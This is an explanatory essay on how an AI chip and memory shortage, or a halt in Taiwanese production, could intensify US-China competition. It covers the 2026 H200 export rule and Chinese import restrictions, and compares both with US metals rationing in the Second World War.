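# How a chip supply crisis could escalate state competition over AI

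## What a chip supply crisis is, and what states could lose in one

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised processors called AI chips, which they link together by the thousand in data centres. People in the field call the processing power of these chips compute. With more compute, a company can train more capable models and serve more customers, so governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat the chips as a strategic good. A chip supply crisis is a period in which buyers cannot get the AI chips they need, either because factories cannot keep up with demand or because new chips have stopped arriving. Buyers faced a shortage in 2026, but the supply of new chips has never stopped completely. How a state would respond to a crisis depends on how much it and its rivals stood to lose, which depends on where the chips come from and who already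 has them.

### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip begins as a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory (a "fab") prints the circuits that do the calculating. The fab's customer, such as Nvidia, designs those circuits. The wafer is then cut into pieces called dies. Next to the dies sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the circuits fast enough to keep them busy. Finally, advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory on one base. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, tracks these three components separately, which makes sense because a working chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be made.

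Very few firms do each step. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), credits Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) with roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Insurance Journal (2026) gives a lower figure, 62 per cent, for advanced logic chips made on the island of Taiwan. The first figure is for a company and the second for a place, and the sources probably also differ on which chips count as most advanced. The difference matters for estimating how much supply would remain if Taiwan's stopped.

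The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration across the whole chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index adds up the squares of firms' market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. HBM, which SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does close to nine tenths of it. The machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000 because ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier. Usage of the leading AI models, the market that gets most of the public attention, scores only about 1,150.

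Nobody can expand this supply chain quickly. A new advanced fab takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, according to CNAS, in large part because of the clean rooms, where one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Manufacturers also hesitate to build, because memory makers have repeatedly started new lines during a boom and opened them into a glut. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three. TSMC and the big memory firms spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the rush for AI chips had already begun, and this left fewer new fabs to make chips in 2026. TSMC has since committed to spending more in the United States, with a total of $265 billion by October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Its first Arizona fab is running, and customers had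 booked the fourth's entire output before construction began.

### A shortage and a halt

In a demand-driven shortage, factories run at full capacity and output grows, but more slowly than buyers want. The 2026 shortage is of this kind, because orders for AI chips exceeded the capacity that a few cautious manufacturers had built. In a supply halt, new chips largely stop arriving. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed the likely causes when it registered to sell shares in October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes the filing's list, which includes war, blockade, trade restrictions, economic coercion, natural disaster, and the loss of Taiwan's electricity or water. A halt could also start earlier in the supply chain, since China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need.

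In a shortage, a rich buyer can usually outbid a poorer one, as AI companies did for years when they took production slots from smartphone makers, but in a halt there is little to bid for. Akimitsu argues that a more expensive input hardly changes the price of the finished product, because each input is a small part of the cost, so the danger in a chokepoint is losing the input altogether. A shortage can still be much like a halt for some buyers, because long contracts tie up so much wafer and memory capacity that a latecomer in 2026 may find none for sale at any price. An export ban is a halt for the banned country but benefits other countries, which can buy what it would have taken.

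States would also compete over different chips. During a shortage, they compete for new deliveries, since CNAS argues that every AI chip sold to China is one that American and allied firms do not get. Once deliveries stop, they can compete only over chips that are already running.

### What a year without new chips would cost

The AI chips already running are the installed stock, and the new ones arriving from factories are the flow. For most durable goods, the stock is much larger than a year's flow, so if no new cars arrived for a year, people would drive slightly older ones. But the stock of AI chips grows so fast that, at any given time, more than half of it is less than a year old.

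If total compute would otherwise multiply by *g* each year, a halt of *t* years leaves the world with 1/*g*^*t* of the compute it would have had. Epoch AI earlier estimated that compute had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a year's halt leaves 30 per cent. But the estimate includes the exceptional surge of 2023, when quarterly additions of compute grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI finds that those additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, and a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that pace, a year's halt leaves 38 to 40 per cent, a six-month halt a little over 60, and a two-year halt about 15.

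Several things would soften the blow, including the stock of chips that operators have bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit) by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. If deliveries had stopped at the end of that year, running compute would still have risen by about 25% in the first case and 67% in the second as operators installed the remaining chips.

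If chip production in Taiwan halted, some production would continue elsewhere. If a share *s* of the planned new supply survived, the world would after a year have (1 + 1.6*s*)/2.6 of the compute it would otherwise have had. That is 45 per cent if 90 per cent of the new supply is lost. If 62 per cent of the new supply is lost, it is 62 per cent, a much milder crisis. The 90 per cent loss is probably the more accurate figure for AI chips, because logic dies made elsewhere still need advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of that too.

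The comparison also rests on a forecast that compute would have kept growing at its recent pace, but growth may slow. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, can keep expanding at their recent rate unless AI starts to speed up the whole economy. If compute would otherwise only have doubled each year, a year's halt would leave half as much as there would have been. AI could also keep advancing during a halt, because researchers can still train new models on the chips they have.

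### Who holds the installed stock

If no one can add chips, each country keeps the share it had when the halt began, and the United States would keep a very large one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of all AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Ownership is similarly concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But an American company may own a data centre in the Gulf, and in a crisis the host government can more easily get hold of the chips there.

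China's one-tenth share is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies also rent chips located abroad, which American rules generally allow. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how many. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the number anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, China would be using several times more compute abroad than it has at home, and Washington could cut off its access to that compute.

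### Why a halt in Taiwan would hurt the two rivals differently

American companies buy most of the world's new AI chips, and most of those come from Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* treats this dependence as a reason for Washington to argue, at home and in Beijing, that a stable Taiwan is good for business. American export controls already restrict China's imports of advanced AI chips and the machines to make them, and bar it from having its own AI chips made at TSMC. China relies more on domestic chips, chiefly Huawei's, which are less powerful and in short supply.

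There is a case that China would lose less. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on how a war would affect the AI race, argues that the fighting would probably destroy the Taiwanese fabs whoever won, while China's own production would be hard to cut off without bombing it. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 72 in the United States and 10 in China. After a normal year of 2.6-fold growth at constant shares, they would have about 187 and 26. If production halted for a year, they would still have 72 and 10. The United States would have forgone 115 units and China 16, and the gap between them would be 62 units instead of 161. If the halt spared Huawei, China would also gain relative to the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Nvidia produces roughly as much in a year as the whole world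 had at the start of that year, so China might go from 10 units to nearly 14. The American lead would shrink from about seven to one to about five to one.

But five to one is still a large lead, and the calculation favours Huawei. Its chips need foreign memory, which a war in the region could easily cut off, and Epoch AI thinks that without it Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. China has also relied on Taiwan more than the export rules suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a "secret pipeline" from TSMC to China, the result of a failure of basic checks that culminated in September 2024. Smuggled Nvidia chips are made in the same fabs. In a crisis, all of this supply would stop at once, and China might well lose the compute it rents abroad too. The rest of the economy would also be exposed. Industries that use chips directly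 produce almost $6 trillion of value a year worldwide, as Insurance Journal reports. Epoch AI, using tables of what each industry buys from the others, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States.

The claim that China would lose less is therefore right about new AI compute but looks wrong about the economy as a whole. For the first year or two, the United States could rely on a stock of chips that China could not match. If the halt continued, the advantage would shift to whichever side had working fabs at home. It is not obvious which side that would be, given that TSMC is building in Arizona and Huawei is short of memory. Leaders in Beijing and Washington might interpret the same figures differently. Some analysts worry that China could see an attack on Taiwan as a way to cut off American chips.

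### What governments might do about it

A government that fears for its chip supply can hoard, by blocking exports of chips, memory or raw materials. It can ration new supply, by deciding which users get it and in what order. It can also take control of clusters (large groups of linked chips) and the labs that use them. This last option is tempting because a state could multiply the compute behind its best lab by reassigning existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute were probably using less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, with much of the rest going to uses like advertising and video recommendations.

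A state can also target a rival's supply. An attack on a data centre does more harm when the owner cannot buy replacement chips. Or the state can seek an agreement with its rival to limit how much compute each uses for training, reasoning that the halt has already stopped both from building up. No government has faced this choice with new AI chips cut off completely. The closest evidence comes from the milder shortage of 2026 and the disputes around it, and from how governments responded to shortages of metals, food, vaccines, rare earths and oil.

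## The AI chip and memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 governments faced their first serious shortage of AI chips. The US government wrote a rule to put American buyers first, but then licensed sales to China. The Chinese government blocked most of the chips on offer, even though Chinese companies badly needed them. Memory buyers with little connection to AI asked the US government to intervene, while the chip industry asked it not to.

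### How short the supply was

In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for its most advanced chips was about three times what it could make. Its lines for 3-nanometre chips, which include Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, had run at about 70 per cent of capacity early that year. By December they were running near or above 100 per cent, CNAS reports, partly because TSMC was putting off maintenance. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress of who loses when Nvidia sells to China, reports that some customers offered double the usual price. Extra money did not always secure more chips. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, and analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

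The median price of renting an H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024, also rose, from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive.

The memory shortage affected far more people, because HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and cars. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so each gigabyte that a manufacturer adds for AI leaves three or four fewer for other buyers. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres would take 50 to 70 per cent of the memory chips made in 2026.

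Manufacturers were expanding output too slowly to meet demand. Total memory output should grow by about 19 per cent a year, according to SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the chip industry's trade association. Suppose data centres take half of all memory and want 40 per cent more the next year. Their extra demand would equal 20 per cent of total output, so meeting it would absorb all the growth and leave other buyers with slightly less than before.

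Estimates of how long the shortage would last varied widely. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Intel's chief executive expected no relief until 2028, and the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030. The 2030 estimate deserves some caution, because memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the opposite risk, that the new factories will eventually produce too much.

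### The January rule on the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such sales, but under the rule they would decide case by case for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed.

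Much of the rule concerns scarcity. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order, existing or new, from a customer in the United States. It must also certify that making the chips will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The rule also caps the processing power sent to China for any one chip model at half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale.

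The cap is loose because it counts years of past deliveries. American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips by 2026, but their old H200 purchases still raised the cap. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia could have sold China between 787,000 and one million H200s. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the limit as high as two million. Even one million would have given Chinese labs about four times as much processing power as China's own factories could supply that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued in December that the volume of sales mattered more than the permission itself, because a few hundred thousand chips and several million would have very different effects on a rival that needs large clusters.

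The new policy applied only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that officials would still review shipments from abroad with a presumption of denial. To qualify, an H200 made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tested samples and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

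The idea of giving American buyers priority came from Congress. The GAIN AI Act, a bill with supporters in both parties and both chambers, would have given them a right of first refusal, requiring companies to meet American demand for advanced chips before selling to China. The bill was still a proposal when the Commerce Department wrote a similar condition into its licensing rule. An exporter's certification protects buyers less than a right of first refusal because it depends on what the exporter declares and how closely officials check.

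Even the rule's supporters doubted that anyone could meet the condition. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praised the certification and compared it to the GAIN AI Act, but pointed out that the H200 uses the same type of HBM as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, so making the rest would require memory that American customers also wanted. He asked for a briefing within eleven days. CNAS later wrote that it was difficult to see how any company could credibly make the certification, and the Institute for Progress noted that officials had published no method for judging one.

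Washington still approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in March that he had licences for "many customers in China". An exporter with unsold chips in a warehouse could perhaps have signed the certification honestly, but it is much harder to see how one ordering new production could have.

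### The argument over ordinary memory

The H200 rule did not help companies that needed memory for cars and laptops. In April Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a state with a large car industry, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to press Micron and its two South Korean rivals to supply American buyers first. If Lutnick had succeeded, buyers in other countries would have waited longer, and their governments might have made the same demand of South Korea.

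In June, nine trade associations, mostly for makers and sellers of consumer goods, wrote to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about an "urgent imbalance" in the memory market. They wanted more factories at home and in allied countries, trade deals, a review of federal chip subsidies and fewer regulatory obstacles, all of which would take time. They also asked the government to ensure that existing capacity reached consumer-facing firms, which was close to asking it to decide who gets how much memory. That request would have put the administration in an awkward position, because it wanted more AI chips. A factory that gave up one gigabyte of HBM could make three or four gigabytes for phones and cars, so consumers would gain a lot of memory for each AI chip forgone.

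SEMI, whose members include all three big memory makers, replied on 1 July in its letter to four cabinet secretaries, asking for tax credits, lighter regulation and time for long-term contracts to work. It warned that interventions affecting prices or capacity decisions "risk prolonging the demand downturn", a puzzling phrase when demand was booming. The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026) took SEMI to mean that interference would deepen the shortage, which fits the rest of the letter. SEMI's members were profiting greatly from high prices and had an obvious interest in keeping them. Still, price controls could well have discouraged companies from building the factories that everyone wanted. The argument is weaker against allocation at market prices, which would change who received the memory without necessarily making it less profitable to produce.

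Companies did much of the rationing themselves. TSMC reserved capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worried that AI demand might vanish. Memory makers favoured HBM, most of all SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier. American buyers kept receiving South Korean memory and Taiwanese-made chips throughout the shortage. Smaller customers fared worse. Phone makers were on course to offer 22 per cent fewer phones under $400 for the rest of 2026 and 2027, according to a July letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna blamed the administration for holding up subsidies promised to SK Hynix and Samsung for American factories.

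China was another possible source of memory. Apple lobbied for permission to buy from two Chinese firms, CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and YMTC, which makes storage chips. Both are on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military. One proposal would have confined the Chinese memory to devices sold in China. Moolenaar and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, objected in a July letter, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). They argued that the purchases would help pay for Chinese military technology and let subsidised Chinese memory drive Western producers out of business. They asked for tighter restrictions on both firms and joint action with South Korea, Japan and the European Union.

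The shortage was therefore pushing American policy in two directions, giving Washington a reason to keep AI chips from China and large American companies a reason to want Chinese memory. The question of Chinese memory was still open on 19 November, when Williams (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, weighed the short-term needs of American buyers against the longer-term risks.

### Why Beijing kept chips out

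Chinese companies were even shorter of AI chips than American ones, but their government did not take every H200 it could get. Officials held emergency meetings in December 2025 on whether to allow the chips in at all, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). One proposal would have made companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each H200. Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

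By July Beijing had reportedly decided to allow limited chip purchases for training models, but wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the stockpile equaled nearly a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

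The policy was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, the unofficial market price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allowed.

Beijing's restraint makes more sense if its officials worried that Washington, which had banned the H200 and then allowed it, might ban it again. A new ban would hurt every company that had built its data centres around Nvidia chips. Every H200 sold was also an order that Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker might have won. Beijing accepted a worse shortage in 2026 in the hope of having its own supply later. Whether this was wise depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve and how much AI progress Chinese companies lose in the meantime.

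Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China stopped on 17 November. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive since the week before, said that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. That is about 90,000 chips at the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying for each H200. Kress gave no reason. Beijing had been refusing most deliveries, and Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had just lost his job over alleged affairs, one of them with a woman whom American investigators suspected of helping Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the Trump administration had also restricted chip sales a day earlier to foreign data centres that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies. China promised unspecified countermeasures.

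### Whether a chip sold to China is one fewer for American firms

A central argument against the H200 sales was CNAS's claim that every AI chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American and allied firms. The Institute for Progress tested this claim by considering chips Nvidia already had in stock separately from chips it had yet to make.

Selling a chip from stock deprives an American customer only if one would have bought it at the same price. There is little sign that American customers would have. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But cloud companies were renting out every older chip they had, and China's reported price of $27,000 was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American sellers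 were asking online. Some American buyers might have bought H200s at China's price, but large customers often negotiate discounts and may already have been able to get them for that much. It is impossible to know without Nvidia's private records.

The claim is much stronger for new chips. The H200 competes with newer American-bound chips for wafers, memory and packaging, all of which were scarce. It uses exactly the same type of HBM stack as the Blackwell B200. The institute calculates that if the supply of those stacks cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200, so on this estimate the delayed chips would have about 1.7 times (0.75 × 2.3) the processing power that China would receive, and "one fewer" understates the loss.

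Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by March, when the Financial Times reported that it had stopped and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, which American firms had ordered. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. CNAS treats the switch as direct evidence of the trade-off, and it probably is, because Nvidia could not make more of one chip without making less of the other. But less than two weeks later Huang said that H200 production was restarting. Nvidia seems to have stopped because it was unclear whether it could complete its Chinese sales, and restarted because Beijing gave new approvals. The American certification, which was supposed to prevent this kind of diversion, does not appear to have determined either decision.

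According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Kress told investors in November that the new limits on foreign data centres would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because so many customers were waiting for chips like Vera Rubin. Her statement further supports the claim, since a company that can sell elsewhere everything it is forbidden to export is in the position CNAS describes. But Kress had reason to reassure investors, and one investment bank expected the rules to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year.

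The chips in Hong Kong also complicate the claim because American firms lose supply when Nvidia makes a chip for China, even if China never uses it. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock before it began making more, and Beijing was apparently prepared to admit fewer than 200,000, so on those figures Nvidia didn't need to make more. At the institute's ratio, the memory in the 250,000 extra H200s could have gone into nearly 190,000 B200s.

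The best argument for selling anyway is that keeping China dependent on American technology matters more to the United States than the chips American firms may lose. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), which appeared before the shortage, argued that cutting China off gives its companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, similarly said when the January rule came out that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on domestic chips and that selling hardware is not enough to keep China dependent. Beijing's behaviour partly supports both sides. Its officials evidently shared ITIF's view that Nvidia chips could hold back Chinese ones, but they kept most Nvidia chips out for that reason, so sales could hardly make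 China dependent on them.

The same sale also affects the two countries differently, which a one-for-one count of chips doesn't show. Suppose Nvidia had made and delivered one million new H200s to China. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its compute would have grown by half. Nvidia would have forgone B200s equal to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is only about 5 per cent of what the world would add in a year if its stock of 20 million grew 2.6-fold. A government that cares mainly about its lead over China would therefore object to the sale even if American companies could buy all the chips they wanted. The objection about lost American supply should fade as new factories open, in 2027 or later, but the one about China's gain would remain.

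## How the United States rationed metals in the Second World War

In the 2026 shortage, chip companies mostly decided for themselves which customers to supply first. During the Second World War, the US government took over that decision for metals. It first ranked orders by importance, but this failed because officials ranked almost everything at the top. In 1943 it switched to the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each part of the war effort a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminium. Most historians have credited the plan with that year's enormous output of weapons, but *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that the plan came too late to explain that output.

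### Why priority ratings failed

In 1941 federal agencies gave military contracts a priority rating, from A-1 at the top down to A-10, followed by the B and C ratings. A manufacturer had to complete higher-rated orders first, so military orders went ahead of civilian ones. But nobody checked whether there was enough metal to fill all the highest-rated orders.

Officials had an incentive to hand out A-1 ratings, because nobody could then blame them if a project ran late. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could also rate their own orders to suppliers, and they usually chose A-1. Before long an A-1 rating was only a "hunting license" that let a firm look for materials but did not guarantee it would get them. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added AA and AAA ratings above those. This process is called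 priority inflation. If a mill has 100 tons of steel and top-rated orders for 150, the ratings cannot determine which 50 tons of orders go unfilled. Adding a higher grade helps only until officials hand it out just as freely.

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to run the war economy, under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears. Within a few months, Nelson let the Army and Navy issue priority ratings and sign contracts without the board's approval. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war economy, treats this as a serious mistake, although the board probably didn't have enough staff to check so many contracts. The services then ordered far more than manufacturers could produce with the available materials, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get more metal. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War,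 compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone", according to HistoryNet.

Time magazine reported that by July 1942 seemingly separate bottlenecks had merged into a general shortage. Scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly that summer and autumn because materials ran out, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

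The board first replaced the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each plant reported its contracts and its stocks of metal, and the board decided how much more it could buy. The reports revealed large excess stocks, but the board had to make a separate decision for every plant. *Victory* (1942), the Office of War Information's weekly bulletin, reported that six days after the deadline, 11,500 of the 30,000 plants had still not sent in their applications for the next quarter.

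### The feasibility dispute

The military's plans added up to more than the economy could produce, so better paperwork could not have solved the whole problem. Three economists at the War Production Board, Simon Kuznets, Robert Nathan and Stacy May, set out to show this. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), Kuznets and Nathan based their case on the size of the labour force and on gross national product, the value of everything the economy makes in a year. A single tank or aircraft programme could look achievable on its own. By expressing all the programmes in dollars, the economists could add them up and compare the total with what the country's workers and factories could make.

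In January 1942 the services planned programmes worth about $60 billion for the year, but the board thought only about $40 billion was feasible. The $60 billion figure was incomplete, since by 1 February the Army's programme alone stood at $62 billion. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute, names the economists' main opponents as General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, Admiral Robinson, his Navy counterpart, and Robert Patterson, the Undersecretary of War. The dispute mattered for strategy as well as budgets because it concerned whether the Allies could equip an invasion force in 1943.

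The military had a reasonable case for aiming high, because ambitious targets can push manufacturers to produce more. American industry beat the economists' supposed maximum for 1942 by 10 per cent, but still fell far short of $60 billion. The economists also argued that impossible targets reduced the output of useful weapons. Factories with too many orders hired workers and ordered machines that other factories needed more. They also got ahead on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones, although a weapon is of little use until all its parts are ready.

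On 6 October Nathan told the board that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, which he said was impossible. The board later put that year's output of munitions, war construction and new war factories at about $80 billion, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same things. Generals and admirals defended their programmes in the meetings that followed, but Nelson, with Roosevelt's support, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise them. By 12 November the Army had cut its programme for 1942 to $31 billion, which was half the February figure and roughly what it received.

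### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Nelson chose Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the board in September 1942, to design a new system. Eberstadt brought together officials, car-industry engineers and advisers from Britain, which already rationed steel. Nelson announced the resulting Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November. It took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July.

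A shipyard building a cargo ship, for example, first drew up a bill of materials, which listed the weight of each metal needed for the ship, including what the yard's suppliers would use and what would end up as scrap. The bill also gave the lead time, the number of months between the metal's arrival and the ship's delivery. The shipyard sent the bill to the Maritime Commission, which had ordered the ship. The commission added up the bills for its whole programme and sent the total to the War Production Board.

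The commission was one of seven claimant agencies, the government bodies that could request metal. The others were the War Department, the Navy, a joint unit for military aircraft, the Lend-Lease office (which supplied the Allies), the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

The War Production Board compared the agencies' requests with the metal it expected mills to produce in the next quarter. A Requirements Committee, on which every agency had a seat, discussed how to divide the metal. But the *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), the board's instructions to industry, defined the committee's decisions as those of its chairman, Eberstadt. An agency could appeal to Nelson. If it still got less steel than it had asked for, it had to cut its programme to fit.

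The Maritime Commission then divided its steel among the shipyards by issuing allotment numbers, which worked like ration tickets. A shipyard used some of its allotment to buy steel plate and passed the rest to suppliers such as the turbine maker, which passed part of its share to its own suppliers. When a steel mill received an allotment number, it filled the order and reported the shipment to the board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The board's own industry branches supplied makers of common goods such as generators and kitchenware, because those products went to too many buyers to trace to one agency.

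Allotments avoided priority inflation because each one was for a definite quantity of metal, whereas officials could give an A-1 rating to any number of orders. The plan did allow agencies to issue tickets for up to 105 per cent of their monthly share, to push the mills to produce more. Agencies could also promise contractors metal for later quarters, up to 80 per cent of the current amount for the next quarter, 60 per cent for the one after and 40 per cent beyond that. This let contractors start long projects before the board knew exactly how much metal there would be.

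Landon-Lane and Rockoff see the plan as a retreat from a more centralised system, though historians often describe it as central planning. Under the earlier Production Requirements Plan, the board had tried to control a long list of materials plant by plant. Under the new plan, it set totals for three metals and left the details to the agencies and contractors, who knew much more about ships and aircraft.

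### What changed, and what historians dispute

The plan did not cover components such as valves, motors and bearings, which still went to buyers under priority ratings. A manufacturer with too many top-rated orders filled the earliest ones first, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for a ship a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed at once. The board already scheduled the production and delivery of some scarce components, such as machine tools and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it began scheduling more. It later tried to trace parts through the whole chain of suppliers, but gave up on the most detailed version a year later because the paperwork was unworkable.

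Components also caused a fight inside the board. Eberstadt controlled the metals, while Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, was responsible for production. Wilson reportedly complained that aluminium was arriving in sizes and shapes that could not be made into the parts his aircraft programme needed. In February Nelson moved several of Eberstadt's divisions to Wilson, and the Army and Navy protested. *Production in U.S.*, a newspaper report from that month, quotes Nelson as saying he was fighting for his life against the services' demands to abolish the board. Roosevelt decided to replace Nelson, but Nelson heard of it and fired Eberstadt first, before Eberstadt's plan had taken effect. The president then let Nelson stay.

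Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly figures to show that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Using statistical tests, they found that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943, before the plan began. The plan's reputation is based on the annual figures. By the board's own measure, munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, and the journalist Eliot Janeway credited the plan in an influential history.

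The board's records also suggest that metal was no longer very scarce. This is how three of the metals fared in the last quarter of 1943:

| | Agencies asked for | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

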